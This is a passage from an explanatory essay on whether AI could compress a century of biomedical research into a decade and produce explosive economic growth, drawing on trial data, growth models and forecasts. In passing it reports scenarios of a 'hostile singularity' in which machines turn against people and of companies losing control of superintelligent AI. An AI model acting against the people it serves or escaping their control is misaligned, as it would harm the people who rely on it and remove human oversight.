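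Smaller trials aren't always shorter, because researchers can't learn in three months whether a benefit lasts for five years. The need to check for safety also limits how small trials can be. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 40,000 people but finished quickly because the virus was so common that enough volunteers caught it within months. Amodei argues that part of the remaining delay was administrative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the FDA held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of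 such meetings.

Amodei also replies that many trials can run at once. This raises the number of drugs that arrive each year, but it doesn't make the first one arrive sooner. It also doesn't help when researchers must learn from one trial before designing the next drug. Amodei expects medicine to need "a few tries". A decade has room for one complete try if each takes 7.5 years, two if each takes 4 years, and six if each takes 1.5 years.

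Running trials in parallel also requires more patients at once. By the FDA's figures, 25% to 30% of drugs that enter phase 3 move on, so each success takes three or four phase 3 trials, with roughly 1,000 to 12,000 patients in total. Ten times as many new drugs would need ten times as many patients, unless AI-designed drugs failed less often or had larger effects.

Amodei's timetable is therefore most plausible for treatments with large effects that show up quickly, such as vaccines against common infections or drugs that shrink tumors. It is least plausible for preventing Alzheimer's disease or slowing aging, where the outcome takes decades to appear. To finish in time, trials of those treatments would need a blood test or similar measure that reliably predicts the outcome, as he acknowledges for aging.

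### What AI cannot look up

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the science writer Niko McCarty leaves clinical trials aside and argues that laboratory work would hold AI back long before a drug reached a patient. AI learns from data, and biologists don't yet have the right data about cells. For example, they have to run an experiment to find out whether a plant gene moved into the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein. Hundreds of *E. coli*'s roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have unknown functions, even though it is the most widely studied microbe.

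Mice are even harder to predict. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest looked normal. Other proteins often take over when one is missing, so researchers can't work out from a list of genes what changing one will do. Many biologists hope to build a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace some experiments. McCarty argues that they would first need far more measurements of real cells, especially of how cells change over time.

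Collecting those measurements is slow. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology starts with copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, who heads the research organization FutureHouse and whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. Rodriques expects humans to stay closely involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

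McCarty agrees with Amodei that AI will speed up biology, and his objection applies mainly to the early years. Some of the delays he describes are engineering problems that AI could help solve. For example, the salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* could replace *E. coli* in some experiments because it doubles in 9.4 minutes, about half the time *E. coli* takes.

The drug company Novo Nordisk told reporters that AI had cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four, according to Ya Libnan. That reduces about 64 weeks of work to 12. This is the company's own claim, but it matches the kind of gain Amodei predicts, in which better choices remove whole rounds of waiting. It would take only about one year off a twelve-year drug development process.

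Some early online commenters made the opposite objection, that Amodei is too cautious. They read him as imagining AI slightly smarter than the best humans that stays at that level for a decade. They expect AI to become far smarter and to control robots that run experiments at least ten times as fast as people do. Such AI, they argue, could put more thought into a single bottleneck than civilization has ever put into any subject, and they don't see how anyone can be sure it wouldn't find a way around it.

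That objection is strong where delays come from ignorance or clumsiness, as with badly chosen drug targets and leaking gaskets, but weaker where regulators require evidence from patients over time. To remove that step, AI would need to simulate the human body well enough for regulators to trust the results, and building such a simulation would probably require the cell measurements that McCarty says are missing. Smarter AI could speed up that work too, but it would probably still take time.

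### AI-designed drugs in trials

The leading test case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI identified the protein TNIK as the target, and a generative AI system designed a molecule to block it. Insilico went from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug in roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. That is two to three times as fast as the usual 3 to 5 years. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the company itself supplied the figure, and critics of an earlier AI-designed molecule said its timeline left out the time spent building the AI model.

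*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial in which investigators in China randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of roughly equal size. One group took a placebo, and the others took the inhibitor at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks and was added to the patients' usual medicines. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

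A difference of about 119 mL is promising, since doctors consider a change of roughly 80 mL large enough to matter. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual people could have changed the average a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that worsens over years, and the investigators designed the trial mainly to test safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that they called for longer trials with more varied patients from around the world.

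A phase 3 trial is now under way. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that investigators plan to follow 320 patients at 47 centers in China for 52 weeks and measure how much lung capacity they lose. The first patient took the drug in September 2026, fifteen months after the phase 2a paper came out. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3, even under favorable conditions (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Each patient takes the drug for only one of those years. Most of the remaining time goes on recruiting patients, analyzing results and getting approval, and Amodei thinks society could shorten that part.

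Insilico has also looked for effects of rentosertib on aging. Its scientists went back to blood samples from 42 patients in the phase 2a trial and applied six "aging clocks", models that estimate biological age from proteins in the blood. By these estimates, patients on the drug were 2.6 to 6.2 years younger, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging*. The effect was strongest around the fourth week. The result is weak evidence for a lifespan of 150, because a drug that relieves a serious lung disease could make someone's blood look younger without slowing aging, and scientists still disagree about how well these clocks predict health.

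Other AI-linked drugs have had mixed results:

- Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug now owned by Takeda, beat an approved rival in a phase 3 trial in June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. But its discoverers relied heavily on physics simulations and chose a target that scientists already understood, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-discovered.
- REC-4881, from Recursion, reduced the total burden of precancerous growths in the bowel by a median of 43% in 12 patients after three months, as Drug Discovery and Development reports. AI found a new use for this drug but didn't design it.
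- ISM6331, another Insilico drug, shrank tumors in 2 of the 5 mesothelioma patients whom doctors could assess at the highest dose, and in 4 of 22 across several doses, according to Insilico Medicine. This was a phase 1 trial with no comparison group.
- Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past phase 1, according to PharmaVoice.
- Recursion dropped a phase 2 drug for a rare brain disease because it worked poorly, as reported in Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down*.

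As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Drugs from companies built around AI seem to pass phase 2 more often. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports, from limited data, that 45% move on, compared with 29% across the industry. If that difference held up and phase 3 success rates didn't change, the same number of candidates would produce about 1.5 times as many approved drugs. But the difference could easily be noise, since among 20 drugs it would amount to about three.

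The number of candidates isn't rising quickly either. Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drugs in clinical testing in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, according to Ya Libnan. Large drug companies say AI has cut the time spent on the early stages of development by up to half, which would save two and a half years in the twelve-year example.

AI has also shortened at least one set of human trials. Sanofi said it saved a year or more on an asthma drug by using AI to skip a study that would have chosen the dose. Such savings are useful but far smaller than a compressed century would require. Aliza Apple, who runs a program at Eli Lilly that shares AI models with smaller companies, responded to a question about claims that AI could cure all disease by saying, "It would be great for them to cure one." In November 2026 Amodei said that trials and experiments would still take time,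 though he believed AI could speed them up substantially.

None of this directly tests Amodei's forecast, which starts only once powerful AI exists. Most AI-developed drugs now in trials came from older, narrower systems. A better test would be whether AI can make one of the tool-like discoveries his argument depends on.

Anthropic offered a possible example in September 2026, when it said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed something useful, but it started from years of human laboratory work. That would be closer to McCarty's view of AI as a help to people who collect data than to the idea of a virtual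 biologist working alone.

### Why mathematics moves faster

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. An AI system can try a thousand approaches to a proof, and the failed ones use up only computing time. It can also reliably find out whether an attempt worked, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The closest equivalent in medicine is a phase 3 trial.

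In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors, so it would be premature to count all 722 as established theorems.

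Lean can confirm that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and judge whether the result matters. If a specialist needed a month for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 60 years of work. So even in mathematics, AI can produce results faster than people can absorb them, although mathematicians can share the reading and AI can help translate the remaining proofs into Lean.

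## Whether faster research would mean faster economic growth

A research result adds nothing to a country's output until somebody uses it to make something. A new drug needs a factory, and a better battery needs lithium from a mine that may take years to open. So even if AI did a century of research in a decade, the economy might not grow by a century's worth in that time.

US growth has held steady at about 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. At that pace output doubles every 35 years. At 10% a year it would double every 7 years, and at 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, in less than 3 years.

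Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put many economists' models of AI into one framework. They conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if research stayed as it is, but that automating research alone might not, because new ideas get harder to find and people would still have to build things to use them. The case for explosive growth therefore depends mostly on automating physical production.

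### How growth could feed on itself

Companies today can build more machines but not more workers. A bakery that buys a second oven without hiring a second baker gets more bread, but not twice as much. Economists often give machines a weight of about a third in production. On that assumption, doubling a country's machines without adding workers raises its output by only 26%, and the next 26% takes twice as many new machines.

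If AI and robots could do everything a worker does, the bakery could buy the second baker too. Output would then pay for more workers as well as more machines, and these would produce more output. In the simplest case, the growth rate would be:

growth rate = (fraction of output reinvested × yearly output per robot ÷ cost of a robot) − fraction of robots that wear out each year

Suppose a robot produces $100,000 of goods a year, its owners reinvest half, and a tenth of all robots wear out annually. If a new robot costs $100,000, including its share of the factory and the power supply, the economy grows by 40% a year. At $250,000 it grows by 10%, and at $500,000 it doesn't grow at all. So replacing labor makes self-feeding growth possible but doesn't guarantee fast growth. Research speeds up growth by making robots cheaper or more productive.

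Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers connected with Epoch AI, described a second loop in a 2023 review of the arguments. Doubling both workers and machines can double output with the same methods. But more workers also think of more new methods, which everyone can use at once. If the extra ideas made everyone 10% more productive, output would rise by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2. For much of history, more food led to more people and more people led to more ideas, so growth gradually sped up. The loop broke when richer families started having fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them.

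In an interview with Besiroglu about the review, the host of the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) defined explosive growth as sustained growth at ten or more times the rates rich countries are used to. Pethokoukis (2023), in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, reported the review's conclusion that such growth is "about as likely as not" this century. Erdil and Besiroglu were most unsure about how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

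Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses industrial data to estimate the speed of the first loop, and finds that a fully automated US economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the method. Governments publish input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity and machinery each industry buys from the others. Researchers can use these tables to calculate how long the economy's machines would take to produce a complete copy of themselves.

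This calculation is better evidence than a guess about future robots because it relies on production methods that already exist. But it gives a maximum growth rate, since it assumes that the economy concentrates on the industries that matter most for copying itself. If people used half the output for homes, holidays and medical care, growth would be roughly half as fast. The calculation also assumes that robots can replace the workers in those industries. Building such robots is the hardest step, and nobody has done it yet.

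Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the step from faster research to faster growth into three stages. In the first, AI would direct human workers, so that people with little training could do skilled physical work. In the second, robots would replace those workers and also build more robots. In the third, nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at a very small scale, could double the amount of physical labor in days or weeks. Forethought expects all this to begin after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. The first stage looks plausible with fairly ordinary technology. The last depends on machines that nobody knows how to make, so the "days or weeks" figure deserves little weight in a forecast for the next decade or two.

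### Weak links

Jones accepts that machines may one day do every task a person can, and that growth may speed up as a result. He thinks it will speed up slowly because of bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times as productive.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a growth model in 2019. As summarized in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), AI automates the production of goods and ideas, and its effect on growth depends on bottlenecks, how new ideas arise, and how easily one task can substitute for another. The model can produce a singularity under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others.

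The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. If it is 0.5, when a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 0.5% more of it. They therefore spend a smaller share of their money on it, and further improvements matter less and less, so even a very large improvement in one task can have little effect on the economy as a whole.

Let s be the share of all costs that goes on a group of tasks, and suppose AI makes those tasks infinitely productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, and the same people and machines as before doing everything else, AI multiplies output by:

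1 ÷ (1 − s)

Software is about 2% of US output, so Jones calculates that infinite software would make the country just 2% richer. If free and unlimited AI labor did half of all work, measured by cost, output would double. If it did 90%, output would rise tenfold. Spread over ten years, these gains amount to growth of 7% and 26% a year, both below the 30% threshold.

The formula leaves out something that matters a great deal, though. When AI takes over half of all work, the people and machines that used to do that work can move to the other half. The remaining tasks then get 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many workers and machines, which multiplies output by the same factor again:

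| Share of costs that AI makes free | Output if nobody changes jobs | Growth per year over ten years | Output if everyone freed moves to the remaining tasks | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% higher | 0.2% | 4% higher | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 4 times | 15% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 100 times | 58% |

The growth rate depends heavily on how fast people can change jobs. For example, a small company has ten people who each do one of the ten steps needed to make a product, and AI takes over nine steps. If only the tenth person can do the remaining step, the company makes no more than before. If all ten can do it, the company makes ten times as much, even though no step can replace another. Lawyers and programmers will not become nurses or electricians in a month, so real economies probably fall between the two cases in the table, and closer to the slower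 one at first.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a weak-links model to US history. It finds that, within individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. In an early version of the paper, growth speeds up over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than without the speed-up. A later abstract omits these figures but still calls the acceleration "remarkably slow".

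Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the assumptions behind that result. Jones's model uses an elasticity of 0.2, lower than in the example above, and assumes that machines take over about 2% of tasks each year, a rate chosen to fit a century of data. It also assumes that production always needs the same list of tasks. The blog's author thinks AI will be far more general than past machines and so will automate tasks much sooner, and expects growth of at least 30%.

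This result depends mostly on the 2% rate. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, they will have taken over 18% of them after a decade, compared with 89% at a rate of 20%. Engineers had to design most past machines for particular tasks, so a system that could learn any office job from written instructions might well spread faster than the historical data suggest. A century of data about looms, tractors and spreadsheets can't show whether it would. But companies still have to reorganize around each new machine, and AI would not automatically speed up the managers, regulators and unions who decide whether they can.

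The fixed list of tasks could bias the result either way. Companies sometimes remove a weak link by redesigning a product so that nobody has to do the slow step. They also invent new tasks, and some of those need people.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* adds some of the obstacles to a model called GATE: cautious investors, workers who are slow to change jobs, and AI developers who don't capture all the benefits of their work. Growth in the model still became explosive near the point where machines could do every economically valuable task. With 40% of tasks automated, growth was 12% a year, similar to the fastest years in East Asia in the 20th century.

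In both camps' models, complete automation can bring very fast growth, but automating a small part of the economy can't. The camps disagree about how long people will keep doing the last unautomated tasks. Some of those tasks may stay human by choice, since many people would want a human judge or nurse even if a machine did the job equally well.

### Where the published figures come from

Sceptics often start from the size of the sectors AI can improve. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a commentary from Oxford, counts manufacturing, law and banking as about 20% of the US and UK economies, and calculates that doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. That is generous to AI, because with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between sectors and nobody changing jobs, the gain would be about 11%. But the 20% share is doubtful. The commentary cites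 an estimate by the author's research group that up to half of US and UK jobs are vulnerable to automation. It also counts construction and hospitality among the sectors AI will barely affect, although robots could do much of that work.

The commentary also argues that medical progress could reduce measured growth even while it improves people's lives. If AI helps people with diabetes and other chronic diseases live longer, but treatments for dementia lag behind, more workers and more public money will go to caring for the old. This would not happen if Amodei were right that doctors will soon prevent Alzheimer's disease.

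Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, gives the best-known low estimate. He projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years in total, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* converts this to 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu reaches it by multiplication. AI can affect about 20% of work by value, companies will find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, and they will save about 15% of the cost of each task:

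20% × 23% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

Acemoglu's multiplication is sound, but the inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023. His figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what models of that time could do, but a poor estimate for powerful AI. If companies automated all of the exposed work and halved its cost, the same formula would give 10%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that low estimates in general consider only models of roughly GPT-4's ability.

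Goldman Sachs used similar methods with larger inputs. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025), the bank assumed that AI could handle 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in a US government database, up to a moderate level of difficulty, and replace as much as a quarter of current work. It left out outdoor and physical jobs and estimated that productivity would rise 15% over roughly ten years. It also noted that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. If AI follows that pattern, the ten-year period in the bank's estimate may not have started yet.

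Anthropic's research institute has published a model that covers most of this range. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030:

- In the modest scenario, AI makes output 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate.
- In the substantial scenario, output is 8.3% higher, roughly in line with what banks and consultants predicted in 2023.
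- In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Output is 32% higher, and growth reaches 15% a year.

The model treats each performance of a task separately, so a company might use AI for some contract reviews and lawyers for others. For each scenario, the economists choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely companies use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new human tasks appear. They use an elasticity of 0.5, which comes originally from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates fall both below and above one. An elasticity above one would mean that people could largely work around the weak links.

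The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the 15% figure shows what follows if AI does nearly half of cognitive work by 2030, not how likely that is. The figure also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and that omission is largely why the model stops at 2030.

In all three of the Anthropic paper's scenarios, faster research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas build up slowly. The economists say this is probably a lower bound because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues included that feedback in the simulation that reached a singularity. Korinek co-wrote both papers, and Jones, whose weak-links argument is the leading case for slow growth, co-wrote the Anthropic one. The results therefore differ mainly because of what each model includes, and much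 less because of disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects much higher predictions from people in the AI industry. Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline.

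Growth of 4.5% a year would still be more than double the present rate. After 15 years, the economy would be 1.9 times its current size, compared with 1.3 times at 2%. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports a response to the claim that people could be ten times richer in 15 years, which is that this would take growth of 16.6% a year and, if that continued, would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. Moll lists five things that would all have to go right first, starting with automation spreading through the economy far faster than it has before.

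RAND compares an economy with AI agents that act on their own to one in which AI remains a set of tools. In simulations covering 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. The comparison assumes that developers have made the agents safe, so it leaves out the harm that could result if they fail to do so.

### AI 2040

The highest growth figures come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo and several others behind *AI 2027* helped write it. *AI 2040* presents the deal as a recommendation but its effects as predictions, so we can fairly judge the growth figures as forecasts of what would happen if governments made the deal.

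The economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Governments then cap growth at 100% a year, or one doubling, by limiting computing power and letting countries trade their allowances. A footnote seems to mean that world output increases 200-fold during the 2030s, which is about 70% a year for ten years. The footnote's wording is "200x orders of magnitude", as a reader pointed out below the AI Futures Project's launch post.

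These figures don't depend on superintelligence. The scenario pauses AI in the mid-2030s at a level where it beats top human experts, and growth comes from the large number of AI workers, which are cheaper and faster than people and double in number once or twice a year. Robots do the physical work. This self-feeding loop runs at close to the maximum speed that Binder calculates.

Under the weak-links formula, AI and robots would have to make 93% of all work free to raise output 200-fold, even if everyone whose job disappeared moved smoothly into the remaining work. If nobody changed jobs, the figure would be 99.5%. The scenario assumes automation on about that scale, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37, and its growth rates follow fairly naturally from that. The timetable is doubtful because it has robots taking over nearly all physical work within several years, and companies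 would first have to build the factories, mines and power stations to produce them.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, objects that the economic argument "isn't great" even for readers who accept the technological one. This makes him doubt the rest of the scenario and the policies it supports. He cites the courtroom rule that a jury may disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness lied once, and suggests treating a scenario with one plainly absurd premise the same way. He usually argues for faster growth, so he has no obvious reason to want the forecast to fail.

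His rule is too harsh on a scenario with many separate parts. If output in the 2030s grew fivefold instead of 200-fold, *AI 2040*'s payments to every citizen would be much smaller, and it would be harder to promise that people's material needs would be more than met. The argument that companies might lose control of superintelligent AI would hardly change, because an AI system could be dangerous without an economic boom. But Pethokoukis is right that the scenario's detail should not persuade readers of its growth rates.

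| Source | Figure | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, in AI Frontiers | Productivity up 0.71% over ten years | AI profitably automates less than 5% of work |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4% higher by 2040 | Automation continues at its historical pace |
| Goldman Sachs, in Cunningham | Productivity up 15% over about ten years | AI replaces up to a quarter of work; no robots |
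| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4% to 5% a year | AI improves quickly but spreads with long delays |
| Epoch AI | Growth of 12% a year | Machines do 40% of tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Growth of 15% a year by 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work |
| *AI 2040*, in Rodriguez and Cox | Growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33 | AI and robots do nearly all work |
| Binder | Output doubles about every year | Complete automation |

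Most of the differences in the middle column follow from the column on the right, so which growth figure to believe depends mainly on how much work AI and robots will do, and by what date. Economic theory is of little help in predicting either.

### A chart with two singularities

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025) charts income per person over the past century and a half and extends the line for several of these futures. In one, AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to growth for a decade, and income stays close to its past trend. In a benign singularity, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends, and income rises almost vertically. In a hostile singularity, machines turn against people, who go extinct, and income falls to zero.

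The chart attracted attention mainly because a central bank had drawn it. Wynne and Derr called the two extreme lines hypothetical and saw little evidence for giving either much weight. They didn't calculate the lines from a model, so the chart isn't evidence that either outcome will happen.

O'Neill and colleagues later drew a similar chart of world income per person from 2025 to 2050, with five lines showing scenarios that range from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. They took each line's growth rate from a different study, which makes the comparison more informative. However, studies of extinction don't usually include growth rates, so the economists had to work some out from verbal descriptions.

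In both charts the good and bad lines diverge from the same point, so growth figures up to that point can't show which one the world is on. Even after that point, the rising line would not prove that a takeoff was benign, because average income doesn't measure whether people still govern themselves.

### What the data show so far

Software is the best place to look for early effects because programmers have adopted AI widely. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

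Weak links would produce this pattern. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 2.8 times as much coding would lead to 30% more releases if coding were about 36% of the work and nothing else changed. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and fix what users complain about. The downloads are more worrying for optimists, because software that nobody uses adds nothing to living standards. Downloads may only be lagging, since users take time to find new products, or AI may have made it easier to release software that few people wanted.

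McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found a similar gap inside large companies. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profits stayed at 37%. AI could still be useful to firms that reported no effect, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices. The survey question also counts firms rather than dollars, so it would miss larger gains at companies that had already reported some. Still, if AI were already transforming these businesses, more of them should have reported an effect on profits.

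Some economists expect such a delay. Ruan describes the "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on training, data and reorganization. Statisticians count this spending but miss much of what the companies are building, so measured productivity can stall before it rises. This may well be happening with AI, but without a time limit, people who expect rapid growth can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing figure. If AI agents spread through most large companies and profits and output were still flat several years later, the J-curve would no longer be a good explanation.

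Investors are betting on faster growth. According to a paper covered in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, AI companies' spending makes sense only if they expect the AI sector's productivity to rise by about 170%, which would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Windfall Trust treats 5 points as the most useful figure because the higher ones require further booms. The calculation shows what would justify the spending, but companies have overbuilt before, as they did with railways and fiber-optic cable. This boom will also end in a crash that slows growth, according to the Korea Times commentary.

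Official statistics also miss some of what AI already does. Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI that people use at home, since most of it lies outside GDP. Someone who gets good free advice from AI about a rash or a tax form is better off, but GDP may fall slightly if they would otherwise have paid for it.

The same economists note that AI has so far had little visible effect on the labor market as a whole, even though people use it far more than before. They think this could be because the effects will stay small or because the economy is at the very start of something much larger. Their three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the figures for 2026 would look much the same in each.

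## Who would gain, and what people would do

An economy can grow quickly while most people in it get poorer. Most adults live mainly on wages, so how growth affects them depends on labor's share, the fraction of all income that people earn by working. In rich countries, this share is roughly 60%. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and companies.

Suppose output triples while labor's share falls from 60% to 10%:

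| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $100 | $300 |
| Wages | $60 | $30 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $270 |

Total wages fall if labor's share of income shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. If that share fell to 10%, total wages would halve in an economy three times as large, and output would have to grow sixfold to keep them level. But if output rose 200-fold, as it seems to in *AI 2040*, total wages would more than triple even at a labor share of 1%.

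The owners' gains would go to far fewer people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, according to figures cited in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026).

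In the example, an 11% tax on the owners' $270 would replace all the lost wages, and a 56% tax would leave both workers and owners with three times their old income. But owners can move their money or lobby against the tax, and a high tax may slow the growth that generates its revenue. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) calls sharing the gains the central challenge, ahead of stimulating growth.

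### Whether wages rise, stall or collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a list of tasks, from simple to complex, with machines taking over the simplest first. As machines take over each task, people move into the tasks that remain. Meanwhile, companies build more machines, which makes workers in those remaining tasks more productive. Wages depend on whether automation or the building of machines happens faster.

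If companies add machines quickly but automate tasks slowly, wages rise. A nurse with better equipment can treat more patients, and hospitals compete to hire her. If they automate faster, wages can stall or fall long before AI can do everything, because former accountants and programmers start competing for nursing jobs. If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse. Few employers would pay a person $200 a day for work that a robot does for $20, and robots would keep getting cheaper.

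In this model, wages can keep rising forever only if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. That seems unlikely once powerful AI and capable robots both exist. Customers who preferred a human would support high wages only for the people they hired.

In all three of their scenarios for the years up to 2030, Korinek and colleagues expect people to move out of office work. They expect office wages to grow more slowly than they would without AI, and wages in other jobs to grow faster. An electrician could therefore benefit from AI for some years, until robots improved.

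Young office workers may already be losing out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They don't find the same pattern across the whole workforce.

A collapse in wages might not show up as unemployment, since some people will work for almost any pay. This is a weakness in Anthropic's proposed response, as summarized in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Anthropic suggests investment accounts and wage insurance now, more generous unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches recession levels, and universal payments only if it rises far above any past level. If most people kept their jobs at half the pay, wage insurance might help for a while, but the universal payments would never start.

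### Who pays, and who could stop the payments

Growiec and colleagues compare ways of sharing the gains using a simple model in which production takes physical machines and instructions for running them, and either people or AI can supply the instructions. As long as people must supply some of the instructions, their labor is scarce and keeps a steady share of income. Once AI can supply all of them, anyone can copy instructions almost for free, and chips and robots become scarce instead. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of those machines, and labor's share falls toward zero.

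The share going to AI software also falls toward zero. A token tax, a charge on each small piece of text or data that an AI model processes, could therefore reduce inequality in the early years but would not support people for long. But this result depends on competition among AI companies. A company with a much better AI model than its rivals could charge robot owners a great deal, and the economic model excludes such market power by design.

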